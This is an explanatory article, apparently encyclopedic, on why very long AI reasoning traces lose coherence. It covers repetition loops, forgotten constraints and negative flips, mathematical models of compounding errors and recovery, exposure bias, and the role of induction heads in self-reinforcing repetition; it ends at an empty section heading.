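# Coherence breakdown in very long AI reasoning traces

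## How a reasoning trace is written and the ways it breaks down

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem or a programming job, it may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and sometimes hundreds of thousands, as it tries approaches, checks results and goes back over earlier steps. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 made the method famous in 2024. Outsiders could read the traces of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, so much of the research since then uses R1 and related models.

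Coherence breakdown is the loss of order in a reasoning trace as it gets longer. The model repeats itself, drops a condition it wrote down earlier, contradicts a step it had settled, rejects a right answer after further reasoning, or never reaches an answer at all.

Long reasoning traces differ from the shorter ones that preceded them because the model can go back over earlier steps. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines a short chain of thought as a sequence in which each step leads to the next and none occurs twice. A long chain has room for many more steps, may branch, and may return to an earlier step to check or revise it. Returning to earlier steps lets a model catch its own mistakes, but it also removes any guarantee of progress, because the model may revisit the same step hundreds of times.

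### One token at a time

To write a trace, the model takes in all the text so far, meaning the question plus whatever it has already written, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole trace x₁ … xₙ after a question q is therefore a product:

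P(x₁ … xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on everything before it, so an early slip remains among the conditions for each later token.

Temperature sets how randomly the model picks the next token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4 at temperature 1, these become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and at zero the model writes "so" every time. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that every open reasoning model they tested fell into loops at low temperature. DeepSeek's engineers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in a late stage of R1's training because higher settings produced incoherent text.

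Earlier text influences the next token through attention. For each new token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to one, so as the trace grows, the model divides the same total among more tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can attend to at once, and both the question and the reasoning trace count toward that limit.

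An ordinary language model can respond to a mistake only by writing more, as Diab (2026) points out in *Reviser*. It may add "wait, that is wrong", but the wrong line stays in the text and the model still attends to it. Researchers have built exceptions. Diab's own small models can move a cursor and delete, and when they have just typed a word twice, they erase it with a probability of about 0.86. But they read the history of their actions, not the edited page, so the deleted word remains in their input. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes a fixed number of slots, each holding one reasoning step, where a new step in an occupied slot replaces the old one. *Sculptor* (2025) argues for letting models remove or rewrite parts of their context, and cites evidence that cutting failed attempts out of the visible text immediately improves what comes after.

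The model also keeps no separate record of what it has established. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) treats the trace as a feedback channel in which the model's output becomes its later input, giving it extra steps of computation and a lasting memory. But what the model writes there may be false, and later computation may ignore it. The model can mark a line as proved, guessed or withdrawn only by writing more words. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers have found signals inside models that track whether an answer is correct, though the models don't reliably use those signals to decide when to stop.

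### How models learn to write this way

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the clearest public account of the training. The key step is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program then compared the final answer with the known result or, for code, ran tests. It also gave credit for placing the working between an opening and a closing marker. Training then made an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

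A = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

This formula doesn't measure the quality of the working, so a meandering trace that ends in the right answer gets the same reward as a tidy one. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" jumped. When DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, accuracy and response length both rose sharply.

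R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 DeepSeek added supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate selected examples. Hu and colleagues call supervised training combined with reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for reasoning models.

At every step, the model can generate the closing marker, or end-of-thinking token, instead of any other token. It moves from its trace to the final answer only when it generates this marker. If it never does, the software cuts the trace off at a token limit. Software can also insert the marker itself. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, did this with R1 on grade-school arithmetic problems and could cut its output nearly in half with little loss of accuracy.

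Many smaller reasoning models come from distillation, which trains a student model on traces written by a larger teacher model. The student learns to check and retry as the teacher does, but not always to make progress by doing so. Pipis and colleagues found that students loop far more than their teachers.

Marjanović and colleagues annotated 400 of R1's reasoning traces and found a regular structure. In a healthy trace, the model restates the problem, works through it once to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer over several more cycles, and then gives a final answer. In one example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the problem is to find the total. R1 gets 3 on the first pass, checks whether "half that much" might refer to something else, decides that it does not, checks again, and finally answers 3. The researchers call this repeated reconsideration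 of the same point rumination. In small amounts it is a form of checking, and there is no sharp line at which it becomes a fault.

### Six kinds of breakdown

All the definitions use the same invented example, in which a model must plan a day's route for a delivery van with twelve stops. The van holds 40 crates, and the pharmacy must get its order before noon.

In a repetition loop, the model keeps writing the same text or rewording the same thought. For example, it checks that the load after stop 4 is 31 crates, says it will check the load after stop 4, finds 31 crates again, and continues this way for thousands of tokens. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appears at least 20 times. This rule is easy to apply but misses paraphrased repetition, which matters because Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning*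 that the meaning starts to repeat before the wording does. They also distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat whole sentences. On problems they chose to provoke looping, rates ranged from under 5% to 62% depending on the model.

A forgotten constraint is a condition that the model notes and later violates. For example, the model writes down the pharmacy's deadline at the start, but 9,000 tokens later it moves the pharmacy visit to two o'clock, after the deadline, to shorten the drive.

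A lost intermediate result is similar to this, except that the model loses something it worked out itself. For example, it calculates that the drive from the depot to the harbour takes 35 minutes, but later uses 25 minutes in its plan.

A contradicted step leaves two incompatible claims in the trace. For example, the model concludes that the old bridge is closed to vans, then sends the van across it without withdrawing that conclusion. If it had written "I misread the map, the bridge is open", that would be revision, which long traces are meant to allow.

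Sometimes the model finds the right answer and then changes to a wrong one, which researchers call a negative flip. For example, it finds the shortest route, at six hours and ten minutes, writes "wait, maybe I should start from the north", and submits a route of six hours and forty minutes. A real trace shows how the wavering begins. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them insist on sitting together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed one of the three, Pierre, in a seat with the other two on either side of him and got 240, but this leaves out every seating with Pierre at an end of the trio. By its twentieth cycle it had also arrived at 480.

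In the last kind of breakdown, the model never finishes. It has a valid route by token 5,000 but keeps comparing variants until it hits the limit, without submitting a route. This can happen without a loop, since every variant may be new, and a model that does loop can still get out and finish.

The categories overlap. A lost result easily leads to a contradiction, and a model in a loop often reaches the limit. A program can easily count verbatim repetition and missing answers, but spotting a forgotten constraint takes a reader who knows what the constraint was. *Know When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce overthinking, tracks repetition, hedging, abandonment and contradiction as separate signals.

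### Reading a document and managing one's own text

Many models can now find a single fact in a very long document, but it is less clear whether this skill keeps their own traces in order. Marjanović and colleagues tested R1 on both. They hid an invented fact in 120,000 tokens of unrelated documents, and R1 retrieved it in 95 of 100 cases. They then asked R1 to name a historical fact, solve ten contest problems, and restate the fact. In 30% of 50 trials, R1 never named a fact. In the rest, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time, and some of the failures were gibberish. With only about 35 usable trials, the gap between 95% and 85% could be chance. The second test also mostly measures retrieval, because nothing else in the trace competed with the historical fact and R1 never had to judge whether it was true.

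Managing a trace requires that judgment because the text may contain errors. After twenty cycles, the seating trace contains three values for one quantity, and the most recent is wrong. Perfect retrieval would return all three but would not show which is correct.

The other difference is that the model generated the text itself. A trace consists of tokens that the model rated as likely, so the flaw that produced a bad line may well keep the model from catching it on a second look. Pipis and colleagues describe a small model counting the eight-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, that are divisible by 22. It misapplied the condition for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake again, several times. In another case the model got stuck restating one fact. The researchers had its larger teacher continue from the text written just before the final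 loop. The teacher made substantial progress, so the text alone did not cause the loop.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of length from the effect of errors. They had models keep a running sum over many turns, and they edited the record of earlier answers to control the share of mistakes. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The largest models they tested nearly eliminated the length effect but not self-conditioning.

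With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging for models given a history of wrong answers, but it is weaker evidence about errors within a single trace, because the set-up discarded the reasoning from earlier turns and the models did not refer back to their old answers.

### Where models stand, and what the evidence can show

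In late 2026 leading models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported task lengths of about a human working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. That report draws on a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the update's full title adds that these capabilities are also getting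 harder to measure. Progress is less even on work that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful.

Models whose reasoning always broke down after a few thousand tokens could hardly do this, so the open question is how often breakdown occurs and under what conditions. Time horizons are only indirect evidence, since they measure task length in human hours rather than tokens, and a model can fail a long task simply because it lacks a skill.

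Other kinds of evidence also have limits. Theoretical results depend on their assumptions. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently, and never corrects itself, it completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, but real models do correct themselves and their accuracy per step drifts. Controlled tasks let researchers find the exact step at which a model first goes wrong, though Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on theirs is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Counts from ordinary traces show how common a failure is, but they are poor evidence that length causes it, because hard problems produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Training experiments can establish a cause by changing one thing at a time, though usually in models much smaller than the ones people use. Agent benchmarks are closer to real work but often record only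 success or failure at the end, so researchers have to guess the reason. Reports from deployed systems include failures that nobody thought to test for, but seldom include the number of uneventful runs for each bad one.

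## Theories of how errors add up over many steps

Even a model that rarely errs will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long enough run. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this reasoning to argue that language models that write one token at a time are doomed, in a March 2023 debate at New York University. He repeated the argument in a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He was still making it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

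The argument takes one line. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

However small e is, this falls towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He would prefer a system that searches for a good answer in an abstract form before turning it into words.

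### The horizon formula

Write p for the per-step accuracy, 1 − e, and t for the number of steps, so that the chance of success is pᵗ. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which that chance has fallen to some chosen level s. Setting pᵗ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the required success rate s is 0.5, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and an accuracy of 0.999 gives about 693. For small error rates, this 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. Raising the required success rate to 90% shortens the horizon at 0.99 accuracy from about 69 steps to about 10.

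Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this. A participant in a 2023 forum discussion, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, complained that such an outstanding improvement "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues, who derive the formula from LeCun's assumptions, see it as grounds for optimism. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. Task length can therefore grow exponentially through accuracy gains that would hardly show up on a test of short questions.

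The formula can also be used to check the argument against what models do. At an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would go wrong within about 70 tokens, and at 0.1%, within about 700. Reasoning models write correct solutions many times longer than either. To get half of its 100,000-token traces right, a model could produce at most about one fatal token in 144,000. Either models are that accurate or at least one of the argument's assumptions is false.

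### Which assumptions matter

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun has conceded part of this, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

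Independence actually matters less than the other two. Let hᵢ be the hazard at step i, meaning the chance of a first error there, given that none has occurred yet. For any process at all, the chance of n steps without an error is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

This becomes LeCun's formula if the hazard is always e. The chance of success still goes to zero exponentially if the hazard varies but stays above some fixed positive floor. If the hazard falls quickly enough, the chance of success need not go to zero. With a hazard of 0.01/i² at step i, a model has a better than 98% chance of never making an error, however long it runs. If the hazard falls more slowly, as c/i for some constant c, the chance of success shrinks roughly as n⁻ᶜ, much more slowly than exponential decay.

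Whether the assumption about recovery holds depends partly on what e means. LeCun's slide shows a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. On a strict reading, a token leaves the smaller tree only if no continuation can lead to a correct answer, so recovery is impossible by definition. But then "3 × 4 = 13" isn't an error in a reasoning trace, because the model can still write "wait, that is 12" and carry on. On this reading, e is the rate of fatal errors only, which may be far lower than the rate of ordinary slips. If e is instead the rate of ordinary slips, it is easier to measure, but many slips aren't fatal. The pessimistic conclusion requires e to be as high as the rate of ordinary slips and every error it counts to be fatal, and I see no reason to grant both.

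### Models that repair their errors

Miranda's alternative is a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that a model on track slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and a model off track gets back with probability 0.05. If aₜ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

aₜ₊₁ = 0.99 × aₜ + 0.05 × (1 − aₜ)

If a model starts on track, has a 1% chance of slipping off at each step, and has a 5% chance of recovering at each step once off, its chance of being on track falls towards a = 0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 83%. At that level, slips and recoveries are equally frequent. The model alternates between an average of 100 steps on track and 20 steps off it. Without repair, a model with the same slip rate would have less than a 1% chance of still being on track after 500 steps.

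This comparison is too favorable to the model for tasks where mistakes can't be undone. Being on track at the end is enough for a mathematics problem, where only the final answer counts. But an agent that deletes the wrong file at step 40 may not be able to recover it, even if it detects the mistake at step 41.

Exponential decay also returns if even a few errors can't be repaired. Suppose that one slip in ten is fatal and the model can repair the rest at the same rate as before. Its chance of having avoided a fatal slip then halves about every 820 steps, compared with every 69 steps without any repair, but it still approaches zero. A repetition loop that the model can't leave is one such fatal state.

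Repair also depends on noticing the error. Miranda has in mind systems with a separate checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, which can reject a bad step so that the model tries again. If the checker is perfect and each attempt fails independently 1% of the time, allowing one retry cuts the failure rate per step to 0.01% and raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 6,900. Retries help this much only if failures are independent, so the small model that kept misapplying the rule for divisibility by 11 would gain little from them. Miranda proposes fitting both models to curves of success against length, to see which better describes real systems with checkers, but reports no results.

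### Unequal tasks

Even if every run has a constant error rate and no repair, the success rate across runs may not follow pᵗ, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.99 per step on half of its tasks and 0.90 on the other half. After 50 steps, it succeeds on about 61% of the easy tasks and 0.5% of the hard ones, or about 30% overall. With the model's average accuracy per step, 0.945, the formula would predict about 6%.

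| Assumptions | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.99, no repair | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Slip rate 0.01, repair rate 0.05 (chance of being on track) | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the tasks at 0.99, half at 0.90, no repair | 30% | 18% | 0.3% |
| All tasks at the average of 0.945, no repair | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

The gap arises because runs on hard tasks tend to fail earlier. At the first step, the hazard across all tasks is 5.5%. By step 50, more than 99% of the runs still free of error are on easy tasks, so the hazard has fallen to about 1%. A researcher looking only at the pooled results might conclude that the model becomes more reliable over time, even though its accuracy is constant within each task. A falling hazard is therefore poor evidence of repair unless the researcher also knows how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

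### Errors that breed errors

Errors can also make further errors more likely, as in the running-sum experiment of Sinha and colleagues. This effect matters when a task tolerates some mistakes or when the model has a chance to repair them. It can't lower the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after a first error.

Suppose that a model can complete a 100-step task if it slips once but not if it slips twice, and that it has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. If slips are independent, it succeeds about 74% of the time. If the first slip raises the chance to 5% for each later step, it succeeds about 46% of the time. The chance of no slips at all is 37% in both cases. As more runs have a first slip, the chance that a run which hasn't yet failed will fail at the next step rises, and it rises faster when one slip makes another more likely.

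Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, describe pᵗ as a survival curve with constant hazard. They warn that it tends to overestimate success because one error corrupts the context for every later step. This reasoning doesn't apply when success means a run with no errors, because the formula already counts a run as failed at its first error. Only something else that changes with length, such as the amount of text in the context, could raise the hazard of a first error. Sinha and colleagues did find some decline in accuracy even when they kept the record free of errors.

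The simple curve can still fit well. Chapra and colleagues found that it explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on two of their three artificial tasks, with up to 50 steps. But none of their five models was a specialised reasoning model, and the tasks left little room to recover from mistakes. In one of them, the model tracks objects on a small grid, and a single misplaced object makes every later position wrong. The good fit is not very surprising, because these conditions are close to the ones LeCun assumes.

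### Errors concentrated at a few tokens

So far every step has counted equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are nearly safe and a few carry most of the risk. Once a model has written "on the other", the word "hand" is easy. The tokens they call key tokens depend on distant text or on knowledge of the world, and include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

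P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others.

The chance of success then depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with n, the length of the text. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, with an error rate of 1% on key tokens and none on the rest. If k is the square root of n, there are 100 key tokens and the chance of success is 37%. If k is the natural logarithm of n, there are about nine and the chance is 91%. If k stops growing at, say, 50, the chance stays at about 61% however long the text becomes. Arbuzov and colleagues think this last case may apply even to a book-length argument, because they believe such an argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions.

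Their evidence doesn't establish this. They cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, but if that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n. The same example would then have 900 key tokens and a success rate of about 0.01%. A small, fixed share of key tokens slows exponential decay by a constant factor. The decay stops being exponential only if the share falls as the text grows. The error rate on the other tokens also has to fall. If it stayed at 0.01%, the chance of success would be below 41% even if the model got every key token right.

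Arbuzov and colleagues also point to majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on one set of grade-school mathematics problems. They argue that if errors compounded uniformly, repeated attempts would only have produced many failures. I don't think that follows, because if errors are independent, wrong attempts go wrong in different places and produce many different answers, so the right answer can be the most common even with a minority of the votes.

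They call their theory a synthesis rather than a derivation, and note that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. The theory is a reasonable guess about why long texts stay coherent, and it focuses on the right quantity. How k grows in a reasoning trace, where a harder problem may well require more decisions, is an open question.

### Exposure bias

In the forum discussion about LeCun's argument, Gwern objected that a model can write down a wrong estimate, then revise it and reach the right answer, so the chance of a wrong answer can go down as well as up. Another participant replied that this didn't address a second problem, which is that a model's probabilities differ slightly from those of human text. If the average difference per token is τ, a person is only about e^(−nτ) times as likely to write a typical model text of n tokens as a typical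 human text of that length. A long output is therefore almost certain to be something no person would have written, and the model's training on human text included no examples of how to continue it.

That calculation concerns likelihood, not truth. By this measure, a writer who always spells "colour" with a u moves away from American English exponentially fast without making a mistake. Unfamiliar text does harm only if the model handles it badly.

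The concern that errors build up over many steps predates today's language models. Models are usually trained to predict each word of a correct text from the correct words before it, but when they generate text, they have to continue from their own words. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) explained how this difference can make errors accumulate. An early mistake puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

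Their remedy was to choose at random, for each word during training, whether the model received the correct previous word or its own guess. The share of guesses rose as training went on. On a test of image captions, scored by overlap with captions that people had written, this raised the score from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing words at random raised it only to 29.2, which suggests that most of the gain came from practice with the model's own mistakes. But training only on the model's own guesses lowered the score to 11.2, because a model's early guesses are too poor to learn from.

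In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used the name exposure bias for the mismatch between training on correct text and generating from the model's own words. They also found a flaw in training a model on its own words while keeping the correct sentence as the target. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the fifth word of the target is "walk", so training teaches the model to repeat itself. Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model finish a sentence and rewarded it for the quality of the whole sentence. They began with an ordinarily trained model and introduced its own words gradually, because a model could not realistically learn this way from scratch. Their method beat standard training on summaries, translations and captions. These were small models writing sentences of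 perhaps 10 to 30 words, so the experiments explain the mechanism but give little indication of how large the effect is in a modern model.

### How the cost grows with length

Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert, provides the mathematics. Suppose that a learner has an error probability of ε in the situations an expert would meet, and has to act for T steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total cost of its errors can grow with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the reasoning. The learner makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all the rest, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is the sum over all t, which is at most

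ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

A learner that has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from an error loses, on average, about 5 steps out of 100, but about 370 out of 1,000. If it recovered immediately after each error, it would lose an average of 0.1 steps out of 100 and 1 out of 1,000.

This differs from LeCun's formula because the chance of a flawless run is the same in both cases. The cases differ in how much goes wrong after the first error, and training can change that. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections together with the earlier data. If the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches is then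 ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

When an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. Similarly, the 2020 work showed that in the worst case, even a learner that can keep asking the expert for help does no better than one that simply copies the expert. So practice on its own mistakes helps a learner to the extent that the task allows recovery.

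### What reinforcement learning can and cannot fix

A language model trained only on human text is like the learner that never sees its own mistakes. One participant in the forum discussion thought it impossible to supply the missing training data, because it would take a collection of model errors, each with a proper correction, many times larger than the internet.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by training the model on its own attempts, including the mistakes, as was done with R1-Zero. If an attempt contained a mistake, a correction and then the right answer, training made that whole sequence more likely. This should reduce exposure bias, and Sinha and colleagues offer it as one of two possible reasons why the reasoning models they tested withstood a history full of wrong answers. The other is that those models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened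 the history's influence.

Some of the bias probably survives, for several reasons. DAgger's expert provides a correction at every step, while a reward at the end of a trace doesn't show which step was wrong. In a successful attempt, slips get the same credit as good steps. If all 16 of R1-Zero's attempts at a question fail, each gets exactly the average reward, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It therefore learns least from the mistakes it never recovers from. The model also practices only in situations that come up in training. R1-Zero's attempts in training never ran past 65,536 tokens, so it had no practice recovering from a mistake 200,000 tokens into a trace.

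Distilled students are worse off because the traces they imitate may show the teacher making and repairing its own mistakes, but not the ones the student will make. In this setting, total error can grow with the square of the trace's length. That would help explain why Pipis and colleagues found that students loop far more than their teachers, although students may also loop because they are weaker models.

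## Theories of why language models repeat themselves and may never stop

Researchers began explaining repetition loops before reasoning models existed, when language models wrote text such as news stories and encyclopedia entries. They called the problem text degeneration, a model's tendency to produce bland or repetitive text, especially at low temperature. Some of their explanations also apply to reasoning models, but others depend on features of ordinary prose.

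### The likeliest text is repetitive

The term "degeneration" comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Ends in repetition | Perplexity |
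|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding (always the likeliest token) | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (keeps the 16 likeliest partial texts) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 12, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 predicted its own loops far better than it predicted human text, so it didn't loop because it had failed to find good text that it rated even higher. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so text in which every word is predictable won't read like human writing. They therefore doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

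Unrestricted sampling avoided loops but produced gibberish. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but together they are likely enough that the model regularly picks one. Nucleus sampling removes them by keeping only the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the software keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation in real language. This explains why the output isn't gibberish, but it avoids loops because the tokens are still chosen at random.

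Pipis and colleagues found that low temperature is also linked to looping in reasoning models. The explanation about human writing applies less well to these models, because a reasoning trace doesn't need to hold a reader's interest and the correct next line of a calculation is often predictable. Holtzman and colleagues also noted that repetition is less of a problem in tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. A mathematics problem determines the answer but not the steps used to reach it, so in this respect a reasoning trace is closer to a story than to a translation.

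### How each copy makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", then measured the probability again as they added more copies of the sentence. They ran this test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeating each one up to 100 times.

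After one copy, more than 90% of the token probabilities had risen, even in the random strings. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that were the model's top choice kept rising until they levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that the model already rated as likely. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it tends to write the text most likely to start a loop. In the human-written Wikipedia text used to train the model, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

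A small rise in the probability of each token can greatly prolong a loop. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence, and each token has a probability of 0.9 given the copies so far. The chance of another full copy is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 0.99 per token, the chance rises to about 90%, and the model will write about nine more copies on average. At 0.999, it will write about 99 more on average.

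The same build-up occurs in reasoning models. In two looping traces from a small model, Pipis and colleagues found that the probability of the most likely token climbed towards 1 once the final loop began. They call this a catalyst, because it makes a loop harder to leave but doesn't explain why the model began repeating itself. The repeated text can also make a better model loop. In one of these traces, the small model kept listing the same sums of three digits. When its larger teacher continued from that point with greedy decoding, all five attempts fell into the same loop. At temperature 0.7, 34 of 50 attempts made progress.

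### Attention heads that copy

Induction heads are the leading candidate for what inside the model raises the probabilities during self-reinforcement. An induction head is a type of attention head, one of the many units in a model that each compute their own weights over the earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads (2022)* defines it by its behavior: if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. In an example from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)*, the text contains "the cat sat" and later "the cat", and the head raises the probability of "sat".

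Copying a repeated sequence takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token some information about the token before it, so in "cat sat", the token "sat" also carries information about "cat". When "cat" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, can use that information to find "sat" and copy it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning (2025)* reports, in a summary of earlier work, that induction heads form abruptly early in training and that disabling them removes most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

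Copying would explain why even random strings reinforce themselves. After ten copies of a string, each token has ten earlier matches, all followed by the same token. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, describes a theory called induction head toxicity, in which induction heads come to dominate the model's output and suppress other heads' contributions. The survey also reports that "repetition neurons", units that help produce repeated text, often amplify the signal from induction heads. But this may vary between models. *Repetition Neurons (2024)* found these neurons in some of the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but saw no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B.

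Copying explains how a loop continues better than how it starts. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave models from the Pythia family the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% led to repetition. They then induced loops of the same text by putting the repeated phrase in the prompt twice, and compared these with the spontaneous loops.

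In the induced loops, the model's confidence started low and rose quickly. In the spontaneous loops, its confidence was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. Two heads were active in both, but in the spontaneous loops they reached full strength only after the text contained two copies of the repeated passage. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that some other process produces the first repetitions, which then trigger copying.

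This fits Duan and colleagues' finding that the meaning of a reasoning trace starts to repeat before the wording does, since at that stage there may be no exact phrase to copy. The evidence on induction heads comes mostly from ordinary language models, and Mahaut and Franzon's outputs were at most 300 tokens long. If the heads sustain loops in long traces, disabling them would be a poor remedy, because a model also needs to copy its own intermediate results correctly.

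### Word statistics and training data

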